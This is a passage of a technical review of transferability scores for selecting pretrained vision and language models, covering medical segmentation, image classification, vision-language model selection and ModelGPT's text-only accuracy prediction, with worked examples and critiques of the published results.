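| InsightRank | 0.433 | 3 of 4 tasks | 0.160 | 0.443 |
| Fixed order | 0.490 | 0 of 4 | 1.126 | 3.574 |
| CC-FV | 0.447 | 0 of 4 | 1.253 | 2.165 |
| H-score | −0.097 | 1 of 4 | 1.526 | 4.997 |
| LogME | −0.107 | 1 of 4 | 1.526 | 4.997 |
| GBC | −0.188 | 2 of 4 | 1.121 | 3.745 |

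A shortlist of three models picked at random would lose 1.753 points on average. CC-FV's shortlist loses only half a point less, although its correlation of 0.447 looks reasonable. GBC's correlation is slightly negative, yet its shortlist loses less than CC-FV's. The fixed order has the highest correlation, as it did on the ImageNet networks, but here it often misses the best model.

InsightRank, the benchmark's own score, compares the candidates two at a time and uses a different statistic for each kind of pair:

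- For two convolutional networks, it prefers the one whose features more often lie closest to the average feature of their own class.
- For two transformers, it prefers the one with *smaller* feature values.
- For a mixed pair, it prefers the one whose classes are *less* clearly separated.

Each model's score is its number of wins minus its number of losses. The designers chose these directions because they worked during development, and the last direction is hard to explain. It may work partly by picking out the convolutional networks, which beat transformers pretrained in the same way in 57 of 70 comparisons.

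The four tasks in the table played no part in developing the rule, so they are a fair but small test. The two heart tasks also have doubtful labels. Experts were still reviewing the annotations for one, and the other had 44 scans out of 546 with no annotations, which were counted as containing no target. InsightRank's shortlist lost no performance on the other two tasks. The CC-FV result comes from a simplified version of the score, so the original might do better.

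Over all nine segmentation tasks, InsightRank's shortlist lost 0.239 Dice points on average. On the seven tasks with complete timing records, fine-tuning all 23 candidates took 1,820 hours of computing, while fine-tuning the three on the shortlist took 245.5 hours. Any shortlist of three would save most of the fine-tuning time. Using the score added 12.4 hours to extract features from every candidate, plus the unrecorded time needed to calculate the statistics.

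The older scores did no better on the five patient-level tasks. LogME's average τ-b was 0.055, or 0.105 when the researchers averaged its scores over four layers. H-score, N-LEEP and GBC all averaged below zero. InsightRank reached 0.352, but its designers had used all five tasks to develop it. Even so, the model it ranked first fell short of the best model by an average of 31% of the gap between the best and worst models.

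### Why segmentation is difficult for these scores

LogME treats every labelled example as a separate piece of evidence. A segmentation scan contains millions of labelled voxels, but neighbouring voxels usually have nearly the same feature and the same label, so they add little new information. This can undo LogME's protection against overfitting. If every image in the LogME example appeared twice, the label of the first copy would predict that of the second perfectly, and the score of the model with private features would rise without limit instead of being the lowest. Neighbouring voxels can have a similar effect, although they aren't exact copies.

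Most voxels are also background. The models in the benchmark typically process blocks of 160 × 160 × 160 voxels, or about 4.1 million. At one millimetre per voxel, a round tumour 10 millimetres across fills about 520 of them, or one in 8,000. A model that marked nothing would label more than 99.9% of the voxels correctly but have a Dice score of zero. A transferability score that used all the voxels would mostly measure how well the features describe background. The benchmark therefore sampled at most 2,560 background points and 256 target points per scan, plus 200 on the target's boundary.

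Sampling doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model's Dice score depends heavily on the boundary between tissues. Two models can separate liver from kidney equally well on average but differ in how sharply their features change where the organs meet. The scores described earlier summarise each class over the whole dataset without accounting for where its voxels lie.

### Scores based on spanning trees

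*Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation of Medical Foundation Models for Segmentation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a score based on which voxels have similar features. It uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. A longer paper, *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models*, followed in July.

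The local part of the score takes small groups of voxels around tissue boundaries and builds a tree for each group from the distances between the voxels' features. It then calculates the leakage ρ, the share of links that join voxels of different classes. Suppose four voxels have the features 0, 1, 5 and 6. The tree links 0 to 1, 1 to 5 and 5 to 6. If the first two voxels are tumour and the others are healthy tissue, only the middle link joins different classes, so the leakage is 1/3. If the labels alternate, all three links do, and the leakage is 1. The local score is 1 minus the average leakage.

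The global part compares the total length of the feature tree with that of an ideal tree, in which links within a class count as zero length. A smaller difference is better. In the example, the feature tree has a length of 6. With the two tumour voxels side by side, the ideal tree needs only the link of length 4 between the classes, so the difference is 2. With alternating labels, a link of length 1 is enough to join the classes, so the difference is 5.

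Tang and colleagues prove that leakage is related to classification error. The link from each voxel to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree. If the neighbour has a different label, that link crosses between classes, and one link can account for at most two such voxels. With *n* voxels, of which a share *R* have a nearest neighbour with the wrong label, it follows that

$$\rho \ge \frac{n}{2(n-1)}\,R$$

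Near-zero leakage therefore means that the frozen features separate the classes almost perfectly. The abstract calls leakage a lower bound on the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve. But the theorem shows that, for large samples, twice the leakage is an *upper* bound on that error.

The global part uses features that have passed through a decoder, the half of a segmentation network that turns features back into a full-size image. The decoder's weights are random. Tang and colleagues argue that random projections roughly preserve distances, and they prove that the tree stays the same if the projection has enough outputs. But even if all the distances between 100 voxels differed from one another by at least 1%, a 95% guarantee would take about 3.9 million outputs per voxel. Their experiments are better evidence, since different random decoders gave almost the same correlations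 on the two tasks they tested.

The final score is a weighted average of the two parts, each rescaled so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the July paper, the weight of the global part is tanh(½ log *C*), which simplifies to (*C* − 1)/(*C* + 1) for *C* classes. This weight is 1/3 for a lesion against background and 13/15 for 13 types of artery against background. The reasoning is that overall layout matters more when there are many structures to tell apart.

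Both papers test the score on seven convolutional networks of the same design, each pretrained with a different method. The table shows the weighted τ on the six tasks that both papers include.

| Task | Tree score, first paper | Tree score, July paper | CC-FV, first paper | CC-FV, July paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-sclerosis lesions | 0.705 | 0.942 | 0.277 | 0.103 |
| Stroke lesions | 0.814 | 0.352 | 0.503 | 0.104 |
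| Head-and-neck tumours | 0.905 | 0.842 | 0.869 | 0.407 |
| Brain arteries | 0.664 | 0.546 | 0.664 | 0.162 |
| Heart chambers | 0.671 | 0.910 | 0.817 | 0.943 |
| Kidneys and tumours | 0.578 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.034 |
| Mean | 0.723 | 0.618 | 0.552 | 0.292 |

The tree score has the higher mean in both papers, but its lead over CC-FV grew from 0.17 to 0.33 mainly because CC-FV's results fell by almost half. The two papers list slightly different pretraining methods and calculate the scores differently, which may explain the change. The size of the improvement depends heavily on how the researchers ran CC-FV.

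The results are also sensitive to the weight given to the global part. In the July paper, a fixed weight of 0.3 produced a weighted τ of 0.97 on multiple-sclerosis lesions, and a weight of 0.5 produced 0.29. With only seven models, a small change in the scores can swap two of them near the top and change the correlation a lot.

The claimed speedup also needs checking. The July paper reports that the tree score takes 15 seconds per task and CC-FV takes 842, a 56-fold speedup. But it lists CC-FV's time on the brain arteries as 1,050.5 *seconds*, while the first paper lists it as 1,050.5 *minutes*. The times also leave out running the scans through the networks, which takes 10 to 60 minutes per dataset.

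No independent group seems to have tested the tree scores yet. The October benchmark comes from largely the same team and uses many of the same tasks, but it doesn't include the tree scores, so it doesn't compare them with InsightRank.

### Classifying medical images

Classification avoids the voxel problem because each image has one label, but the older scores have mostly done poorly here too. *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks* (Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues, 2023) tested seven scores on melanoma, breast-cancer tissue and brain tumours, and found none that predicted performance reliably.

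In *On dataset transferability in medical image classification*, Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test that compared pretraining datasets and network designs separately. They trained more than 20,000 models to establish the true rankings on 11 medical datasets, with an average of 100 training images per class. The dataset comparison used 14 versions of a small network, ResNet-18, each pretrained on different data, and the design comparison used nine networks, all pretrained on ImageNet.

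Their own score, LPFU, tries to correct what they call self-source bias. A score based only on frozen features will tend to pick a model pretrained on the target dataset itself, even though a model pretrained on larger and more varied data often does better after fine-tuning. LPFU therefore multiplies two numbers. One measures how well the features predict the labels, after a linear transformation that pulls images of the same class together. The other estimates how readily the network will learn new local patterns:

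$$S_{FU} = \frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{conv2}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{\text{conv1}}\rVert}$$

The gradients ∇ measure how strongly one training step would change the weights of the network's second and first layers. LPFU rescales the gradient ratio and the feature score to run from 0 to 1 across the model zoo, then multiplies them. The model with the lowest gradient ratio therefore gets a final score of 0, however good its features are.

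The table shows the average weighted τ over the target datasets. An asterisk means that Juodelyte and colleagues reversed the score.

| Score | Same design, different pretraining data | Different designs, ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| LPFU | 0.52 | 0.26* |
| N-LEEP | 0.41 | 0.14* |
| LEEP | 0.35 | 0.28* |
| LogME | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| SFDA | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| NCTI | 0.18 | 0.10* |

The scores were moderately useful for choosing between pretraining datasets. LogME's weighted τ was positive on all 11 targets, though never above 0.58. SFDA's average covers only nine targets because SFDA gave every model a score of 1.0 on the two binary classification datasets. These had only about 200 training images for 512 features, too few for SFDA's projection. LPFU had the highest average, but its lead over N-LEEP, LEEP and LogME was not statistically significant.

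Always choosing the ImageNet model would have been right on seven of the 11 targets. On retinal scans, though, that model reached an AUROC of only 92.6%, compared with 96.9% for a model pretrained on other medical images. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

The scores failed at choosing between designs. Most of them, including LPFU, tended to rank the models backwards, so Juodelyte and colleagues reversed them. This raised the correlations, but a user with a new dataset can't know in advance whether to reverse a score. Even after the reversal, no score had a positive correlation on every target.

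The true rankings can also be unreliable. Claßen and colleagues fine-tuned 12 pretrained versions of ResNet-18 on each of eight medical datasets, choosing the training settings once for accuracy and once for AUROC. On the breast-ultrasound images, the model pretrained on colon tissue tied with three others for second place by accuracy but ranked eleventh by AUROC. The test set has only 156 images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. On blood cells, every model had an AUROC of at least 0.99, and the ranking depended on differences in the third decimal place.

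All seven scores they tested agreed poorly with both rankings. They attribute this to the medical domain rather than to the choice between accuracy and AUROC. That is plausible, but they ran no comparison on everyday photographs, and no score can agree well with a ranking that is partly noise. On abdominal scans, networks trained from scratch slightly outperformed all the fine-tuned models. A user can't learn this from transferability scores, which only compare pretrained models with one another.

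### Language models

In 2021, You and colleagues also tested LogME on text, using seven tasks from GLUE, a collection that includes judging whether a review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. They compared eight popular models, including RoBERTa, BERT variants and ALBERT, using accuracies published by Hugging Face instead of fine-tuning the models themselves. They highlighted a weighted τ of 1 on three tasks as evidence of "surprising effectiveness".

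The raw numbers make this less impressive. Hugging Face had published results for all eight models on only one task. Five of the seven tasks, including the three with perfect rankings, had results for only four models: RoBERTa, a smaller "distilled" version of it, and two distilled versions of BERT. RoBERTa was the most accurate model on all seven tasks. Singh and colleagues also point this out for the six tasks they reprint.

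A fixed order does just as well here. The table compares LogME with the order RoBERTa, distilled RoBERTa, uncased BERT, cased BERT on the five tasks with four models. (The uncased version ignores capital letters.)

| Task | LogME's weighted τ | Fixed order's weighted τ |
|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.73 | 1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 1 | 1 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 1 | 1 |
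| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 1 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The fixed order benefits from hindsight, but anyone might have guessed that a full-size model would beat a smaller copy of itself. Three perfect rankings of four models would be very unlikely by chance if the tasks were independent. But the true order barely changes between tasks, so the three rankings amount to little more than one success. LogME's perfect result on RTE also depends on a difference between the two BERT models that is too small to show in the published scores, which are both −0.725.

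LogME did less well when there were more models. Its weighted τ was 0.68 on the task with six models and 0.66 on the task with eight. Of the eight, LogME ranked the second most accurate, ELECTRA-small, seventh. Choosing the model with the highest LogME would still have lost no accuracy on any of the seven tasks, but the same is true of always choosing RoBERTa.

Later research tested LogME on ten language tasks. Some were classification tasks, and others were structured prediction tasks, in which the model labels parts of a text, such as individual words. LogME correlated positively with final performance in 94% of the set-ups. This is better evidence than the GLUE test, although a positive correlation can still be weak. The research also compared LogME scores with practitioners' rankings, and found that the scores were more robust than intuition and sometimes identified good models that people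 would not have expected.

These tests used encoders, which turn a text into features, but people now often fine-tune large language models to write whole answers. LogME doesn't apply directly to that task because an answer is not a single label. Treating every word as a label would create the same problem as in segmentation, where many examples are closely related, and would add tens of thousands of classes. A score may also be less useful for these models. If Zhang and colleagues are right that fine-tuned language models rank in nearly the same order on different tasks, a user could test the candidates on a few existing tasks and reuse that order for a new one.

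## Scores that need target images but no labels

LogME and similar scores compare a model's features with the correct labels. For medical scans or rare birds, an expert has to supply those labels, while the images may cost almost nothing. A score that uses only unlabelled images must rely on the model's own predictions, so it provides no direct evidence that those predictions are right.

### Training a model on its own guesses

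Kazemi and colleagues proposed such a score alongside the stress test described earlier. It starts by giving each target image a pseudo-label, which is the model's own most probable output:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max \phi(x)$$

A pretrained network has no head for the new classes yet, so for an ImageNet model this label is presumably one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. (The paper also tests self-supervised networks, which have no categories, and does not explain what their pseudo-labels are.) The model then trains for two epochs, or passes through the target images, as if the pseudo-labels were correct. This moves its weights from θ to θ′, and the less they move, the higher the score:

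$$T = -W_1(\theta, \theta'), \qquad W_1(P, Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

*W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance. Each γ is a plan that turns one distribution into the other by pairing values from *P* with values from *Q*, and the distance is the average movement under the plan that moves values least. For two lists of numbers of equal length, that plan sorts both lists and pairs them in order. If three weights of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 become −0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the average movement is 0.1, so the score is −0.1.

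The distance compares the two lists but ignores which weight has which value. If training only swapped the values of the first and third weights, the distance would be zero, even though the network would compute something different.

The idea comes from Projection Norm, an earlier method for predicting how accurate a classifier will be on images unlike its training data. The reasoning is that a model already suited to the target images needs little change to fit them.

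Unlike LogME, this score needs no labels but does need some training. On the aircraft photographs, the two epochs took 425 seconds when training the whole network and 144 seconds when training only the head. Kazemi and colleagues do not state whether these times cover one network or all eleven. Either way, the score takes far less time than full fine-tuning, for which they tried 16 combinations of settings.

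The table compares the weight-shift score with SFDA, which uses labels, on the five zoos of eleven networks. The figures are mean weighted τ.

| Pretraining dataset | Weight shift, full fine-tuning | SFDA, full fine-tuning | Weight shift, head only | SFDA, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.458 | 0.501 | 0.523 | 0.453 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.358 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.384 |
| Flowers | 0.302 | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
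| Caltech-101 | 0.304 | 0.323 | 0.325 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.309 | 0.292 | 0.356 | 0.321 |
| Mean | 0.346 | 0.390 | 0.387 | 0.374 |

(For full fine-tuning, the weight-shift figures average the paper's results for each target dataset, without transfers from a dataset to itself. The paper's own averages include two such transfers and differ by up to 0.05.)

Scoring models without labels therefore works nearly as well as SFDA, which needs them. When only the head is trained, the weight-shift score even has a small lead, which Kazemi and colleagues describe as a 3.5% improvement. That lead may exist partly because the true accuracies were measured after two epochs of head training, and the score also comes from two epochs of training.

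All these correlations are still low. The weight-shift score averages 0.45 on the six target datasets where Singh and colleagues' fixed order of ImageNet networks averaged 0.91, and the fixed order needs neither labels nor training.

### When a confident model is wrong

The size of the weight change depends heavily on the model's confidence. Training on a pseudo-label lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that label. The gradient with respect to the label's logit has size 1 − *p* whether or not the label is correct, so it is 0.4 for a model that is 60% sure and 0.01 for one that is 99% sure.

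Suppose model P is right about 90% of the images but only 60% sure of each answer, and model Q is right about half of them but always 99% sure. At the start of training, the gradient on Q's outputs is a fortieth the size of the gradient on P's. Q's weights will probably change less, which would give Q the higher score. A network that was confidently wrong about every image could score almost as well as a perfect one.

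This can happen for several reasons. The old categories may have nothing to do with the new task, as when an ImageNet model predicts a dog's breed with high confidence but the task is to judge whether the dog is overweight. A badly matched network may also give nearly every image the same label, which is easy to fit. Differences in training recipe matter too, because multiplying all a network's final outputs by ten leaves its predictions unchanged but makes it far more confident. Kazemi and colleagues did not measure their networks' confidence, so it is unclear how often this distorted their score.

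### Agreement between models

A second model can provide a partial check on the first. In the studies of agreement between classifiers that Zohar and colleagues list, more agreement goes with higher accuracy. When there are only two classes, agreement can even reveal the accuracies exactly. Let *a* be twice a model's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be twice the share of images on which models *i* and *j* agree, minus 1. If the models make their mistakes independently, then

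$$c_{ij} = a_i a_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Three models are enough to solve for their accuracies without labels. The method fails if the models share mistakes. In the table, models A and B are 80% accurate and model C is 90% accurate. The last column shows the estimates when A and B always make the same mistakes and C's mistakes are independent of theirs.

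| Model | True accuracy | Estimate, all mistakes independent | Estimate, A and B share all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 74% |

Since A and B never disagree, the formula treats them as always right. It then estimates C's accuracy as the share of images on which C agrees with them, so C ranks last even though it is the best model.

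Models in a real model zoo are likely to share mistakes. The 43 VLMs that Kwon and colleagues list include two versions of ViT-B/32 trained on the same images and apparently saved one epoch apart, and a similar pair of the larger ViT-L/14. Even models with different designs often learn from overlapping web data and may pick up the same errors.

Agreement can rank models correctly even when it misestimates their accuracies, as long as shared mistakes raise every model's agreement by about the same amount. This condition fails in a zoo with one large family and a few unusual models. Measuring agreement also requires all the models to choose among the same classes. VLMs can do this once the user supplies the class names, but an ImageNet network first needs a new head, which takes labels to train.

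### Choosing a VLM by its confidence

Class names help other label-free scores as well, because they let a VLM make predictions for the target task. The simplest score is the average probability that a VLM gives to its top class. *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea into VEGA, a score that needs only unlabelled target images and the class names. VEGA classifies each image zero-shot, then adds two numbers to get the score.

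The first measures how close the images lie to the text of their assigned class. With *N* images *x*ᵢ and text features *t*ₖ, it is

$$s_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k\;\frac{e^{\cos(x_i,\,t_k)/0.05}}{\sum_{k'} e^{\cos(x_i,\,t_{k'})/0.05}}$$

The printed formula divides by the number of classes instead of the number of images, but the paper states that the result lies between 0 and 1, which requires the version above. This score is the average confidence again, except that the similarities are divided by 0.05, which magnifies small differences between them. If an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with one class and 0.25 with the only other class, its confidence is 0.51 without the division and 0.73 with it.

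The second number compares how the classes are arranged in the image features and in the text features. For every pair of classes, VEGA calculates the distance between their image features, using the same Gaussian formula as GBC, and the distance between their text features. It then takes the Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. A VLM scores well if the two arrangements are similar, for instance if cats are closer to dogs than to trucks in both.

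Ding and colleagues tested VEGA on ten datasets with three model zoos. In the last zoo, every combination of a model and a prompt template (the wording around the class name) is a separate candidate. The percentage columns give the mean zero-shot accuracy of the chosen candidate and of the best one.

| Zoo | τ, VEGA | τ, plain confidence | VEGA's choice | Choice by plain confidence | Best candidate |
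|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 CLIP models | 0.62 | 0.55 | 62% | 62% | 66% |
| 17 VLMs from ten pretraining methods | 0.64 | 0.52 | 67% | 63% | 67% |
| 10 CLIP models × 10 prompts | 0.56 | 0.48 | 58% | 55% | 63% |

Most of VEGA's predictive power comes from its confidence half, which alone had a τ of 0.60 in the first zoo. The class-layout half alone had a τ of 0.01 in the second zoo. Other label-free scores did much worse on the 31 CLIP models. One rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and tested whether the VLM could name the angle, and it had a τ of 0.03.

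A VLM's confidence thus seems to be a better guide than the argument about confident but wrong models would suggest. One reason may be that the CLIP models learned from similar objectives, so their confidence values are roughly comparable. The second zoo is also easier than it looks, because avoiding the worst models already gives a good result. It includes models specialised in biology or medical images, and one of the rejected scores chose models with a mean accuracy of only 10%.

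VEGA's failures are concentrated in a few datasets. Among the 31 CLIP models, its choice matched the best model's accuracy, to the nearest percentage point, on six of the ten datasets. On MNIST (handwritten digits), its choice reached 58%, while the best model reached 76% and a text-only score picked a model with 73%. On photographs of house numbers, VEGA's choice was ten points below the best. Reading digits is an unusual task for models that learned mainly from captioned photographs, and users most need help with unusual tasks.

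### Comparing tasks by how a network processes them

In *Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use Directional Conductance Divergence (DCD) to find reference datasets similar to the target, without using confidence. They assume that a model will rank on the target roughly as it did on those datasets.

Their measure of resemblance is specific to each model. The image encoder of a VLM consists of a series of blocks, and layer conductance measures how much each block contributes to the output for a given image. The calculation fades the input in from a baseline, such as a blank image, and tracks each internal unit *y* along the way:

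$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial s}\,ds$$

Here *s* runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full image). *F* would normally be the score of the correct class, but there are no labels, so Yang and colleagues use the length of the image's feature vector. Averaging the absolute conductance over the units in a block and over the images gives one number per block. Call these numbers *v*ᵢ for the target and *r*ᵢ for a reference dataset. The divergence is

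$$D = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{|v_i - r_i|}{v_i}$$

where the weights *a*ᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for the blocks that contribute most on the target. The measure is deliberately lopsided. A reference dataset that also relies on some other block loses little if the target barely uses that block.

Suppose an encoder has two blocks and the target gives *v* = (2, 1). Reference dataset X gives (2, 0.5) and Y gives (1, 1), so each has half the target's value in one block. Yang and colleagues' settings weight the first block 0.75 and the second 0.25, which makes *D* 0.12 for X and 0.38 for Y. DCD then gives each dataset a weight proportional to e^(−γ*D*). With γ = 4, one of the values they tried, X gets 0.73 and Y gets 0.27. If the model came 3rd on X and 20th on Y, its predicted rank on the target is 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 20, or about 7.6.

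There is only weak evidence that conductance captures what makes two tasks alike. If it does, a model's accuracies should differ less on tasks with similar conductance. Yang and colleagues tested this on five VLMs and found rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.13. Class-name similarity did worse, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.03. DCD also never runs the text encoder, so it cannot detect that a VLM handles the target's class names badly unless the same weakness lowered the VLM's rank on the reference datasets.

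The overall results are better than those correlations suggest. Yang and colleagues tested 48 VLMs on 21 datasets, treating each dataset in turn as the target. They used one image from the target and 25 from each reference dataset. Their main measure, NDCG@5, gives more credit for ranking good models near the top and equals 1 for a perfect list. DCD reached 0.707, compared with 0.524 when all reference datasets counted equally. A much simpler method, which averaged a model's ranks over reference datasets from the same hand-made group as the target, reached 0.609.

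Like the τ in language-only papers, this version of NDCG covers only models that appear in both the predicted and the true top five, so it is a poor guide to how much accuracy the user gains. Conductance also takes more compute than a single forward pass, because it needs gradients at several points of the fade for every candidate.

### Gains over the best general model

A user who knows nothing about the target task can still choose the VLM with the highest ImageNet accuracy, which is the natural baseline for all these methods. Two other methods also belong in the comparison, although neither uses target images. *Vision-Language Model Selection and Reuse for Downstream Adaptation* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents MLL, which gives each model "labels" that describe what it is good at. *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (Li, Liu and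 colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which image encoder to join to a language model before training the pair.

| Method | Target data used | Other inputs | Output | Result | Same measure for the ImageNet favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEGA | unlabelled images, class names | none | one score per VLM | no comparison | – |
| DCD | one unlabelled image | unlabelled images and model rankings from 20 reference datasets | ranking of VLMs | NDCG@5 of 0.707 | 0.539 |
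| MLL | class names, task description | reference images of 9,055 concepts | one or more VLMs for each class | accuracy of 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | none | 1,000 image–text pairs | one distance per image encoder | benchmark average of 66.4 | 64.6 |

Ding and colleagues describe picking the VLM with the highest ImageNet accuracy as a strong baseline, but they leave it out of their experiments because, they say, it requires a large labelled dataset. That is a weak reason, since users can look up published ImageNet accuracies for many popular VLMs.

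MLL tests every VLM in advance on up to 75 images of each of 9,055 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning. For a new task, GPT-4 writes a caption for each class, and a text model finds the concepts with the most similar descriptions. MLL predicts a VLM's performance on "spaniel" from its results on spaniel-like concepts, mixed with its average over all the classes to reduce the advantage of models that do well on only a few. The final prediction for an image is the class with the highest confidence among the models chosen for each class.

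MLL can choose a different model for each class, so its gain of 1.9 points over 17 datasets compares a possible mixture of models with a single one. When Tan and colleagues combined the three best ImageNet models instead, accuracy was 65.0%, and MLL with one model per class was 1.2 points better. On slides of possible tumour tissue, a two-class task, MLL got 50.0% and the best ImageNet model got 53.3%. All the reference images come from ImageNet and its variants, so they contain little that resembles a microscope slide.

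Tan and colleagues also treat confidence in the opposite way to VEGA. They point out that VLMs are often overconfident, so they give more confident models less weight when several models vote on a class.

Li and colleagues use "vision-language model" for a different kind of system, a chatbot that can answer questions about images. Its builders take an existing image encoder and an existing language model and train them together, which took 68 GPU-hours per pair in these experiments. The two parts produce features of different sizes, so their features can't be compared directly. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance instead compares distances *within* each space:

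$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{x,x',y,y'}\big|\,d(x,x') - d(y,y')\,\big|\;\pi_{x,y}\,\pi_{x',y'}$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are images, *y* and *y*′ are texts, and π is a matching between images and texts. The distance is small if images that the encoder places close together are matched to texts that the language model also places close together. Li and colleagues calculate this distance in about a minute and choose the encoder with the smallest one.

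Among encoders with at least 500 million weights, the one this method chose beat the one chosen by zero-shot accuracy by 1.8 points with the language model Qwen and by 0.7 with Llama. Among smaller encoders, both methods chose the same one. The winning large encoder was the same for Qwen and Llama, so the two gains should count as little more than one success.

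## ModelGPT: predicting zero-shot accuracy from text alone

Unlike VEGA and DCD, ModelGPT needs no images from the target dataset. The user supplies the class names and a word or two each about the task, such as "classification", and the kind of image, such as "satellite images". ModelGPT then predicts how accurate each candidate VLM will be at zero-shot classification on that task. It is a group of baseline methods that Zohar and colleagues built to show that a model can be selected from text alone.

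The method can use captions in place of images because a VLM's text and image encoders share a feature space. If the text encoder places captions about cats near the class name "cat", the image encoder may place photographs of cats there too. Captions are imperfect substitutes, partly because a VLM's image features are systematically offset from its text features, which is known as the modality gap.

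### Writing the captions and synonyms

GPT-3.5 writes two sets of text for every class. The first contains 50 captions for imaginary images of the class. Zohar and colleagues explain that they prompted for "long and confusing" captions because the captions otherwise varied too little.

The second set lists synonyms and broader categories. The prompt's example is "chair", with the answers furniture, seat, bench, armchair and sofa. Several are not synonyms, since a bench is not a chair and "furniture" also covers tables.

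Each VLM's text encoder then turns all this text into features. The class names go through the same procedure as in ordinary zero-shot classification with CLIP. The encoder processes each name in several templates, such as "a photo of many" or "a bad photo of a" followed by the name. ModelGPT scales the resulting features to length 1, averages them, and scales the average to length 1 again:

$$\bar{t}_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\frac{t_{c,j}}{\lVert t_{c,j}\rVert}, \qquad t_c = \frac{\bar{t}_c}{\lVert \bar{t}_c\rVert}$$

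Here *t*_{c,j} is the feature of class *c* in template *j*, and *P* is the number of templates. The VLM would use the same class features *t*_c to classify real images, and the only difference here is that captions replace the images.

### The six text scores

The first two scores use the captions in place of test images. Caption accuracy is the share of captions whose feature is closest to the feature of their own class. Caption F1 uses the same predictions but combines precision (the share of captions assigned to a class that belong to it) with recall (the share of a class's captions that the VLM assigns to it).

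Captions turned out to be too easy to classify, probably because they usually contain the class name. Caption accuracy was close to 100% for many models and datasets, so it had little relation to accuracy on images. Zohar and colleagues therefore add random Gaussian noise to each caption's feature to imitate the variation among real images of a class. With *N* captions *d*_{c,k} for each of *C* classes, caption accuracy becomes

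$$\frac{1}{CN}\sum_{c}\sum_{k}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j\,\cos(d_{c,k}+\varepsilon,\;t_j) = c\Big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,0.1^2 I)$$

The symbol 1 in front of the bracket is an indicator function, which equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Zohar and colleagues compared caption accuracy with true accuracy on images at several noise levels. As the standard deviation of the noise increased, the match improved up to 0.1 and then got worse.

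The noise is the same size for every VLM and every class, although photographs of flowers may vary less than photographs of dogs. It averages to zero, so it can't reproduce the offset between image and text features. It also makes the results partly random, so Kwon and colleagues later averaged ModelGPT's results over ten random seeds.

The other four scores, which Zohar and colleagues call granularity scores, are average cosine similarities:

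$$\text{Fisher} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \max_{j\neq c}\cos(t_c, t_j), \qquad \text{silhouette} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \max_{j\neq c}\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\cos(d_{c,k}, t_j)$$

$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{1}{CN}\sum_c\sum_k\cos(d_{c,k}, t_c), \qquad \text{synonym consistency} = \frac{1}{CN}\sum_c\sum_k\cos(u_{c,k}, t_c)$$

The Fisher criterion measures how close each class name lies to the nearest other class name, and the silhouette score measures how close a class's captions lie to the nearest wrong class. Dispersion measures how close the captions lie to their own class, and synonym consistency measures the same for the synonyms, whose features are *u*_{c,k}.

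Three of the scores have misleading names. In statistics, a high Fisher criterion or silhouette score means the classes are well separated, but here it means they are close together. A high dispersion score means the captions are tightly grouped. This doesn't affect the predictions, because the regression described below can give any score a negative weight.

High synonym consistency can also be a bad sign. A text encoder that gave "cat", "dog" and the broader term "animal" nearly the same feature would get a high score, although it could hardly tell cats from dogs.

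### One caption followed through

Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog" and a VLM's features have only two numbers. Its feature for "cat" is (1, 0) and its feature for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8). Each class has one caption instead of 50. The captions, which Yi and colleagues give as typical, are "A cat is catching a mouse", with feature (0.96, 0.28), and "A dog is barking at a stranger", with feature (0.28, 0.96).

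The cat caption has a similarity of 0.96 with "cat" and 0.80 with "dog", so without noise the VLM classifies it correctly. Adding noise shifts the difference between the two similarities by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 times the distance between the two class features. Scaling the noisy feature back to length 1 doesn't change which class is closer, so the probability of a correct answer is

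$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.96 - 0.80}{0.1 \times \lVert t_{\text{cat}} - t_{\text{dog}}\rVert}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.16}{0.0894}\right) \approx 0.96$$

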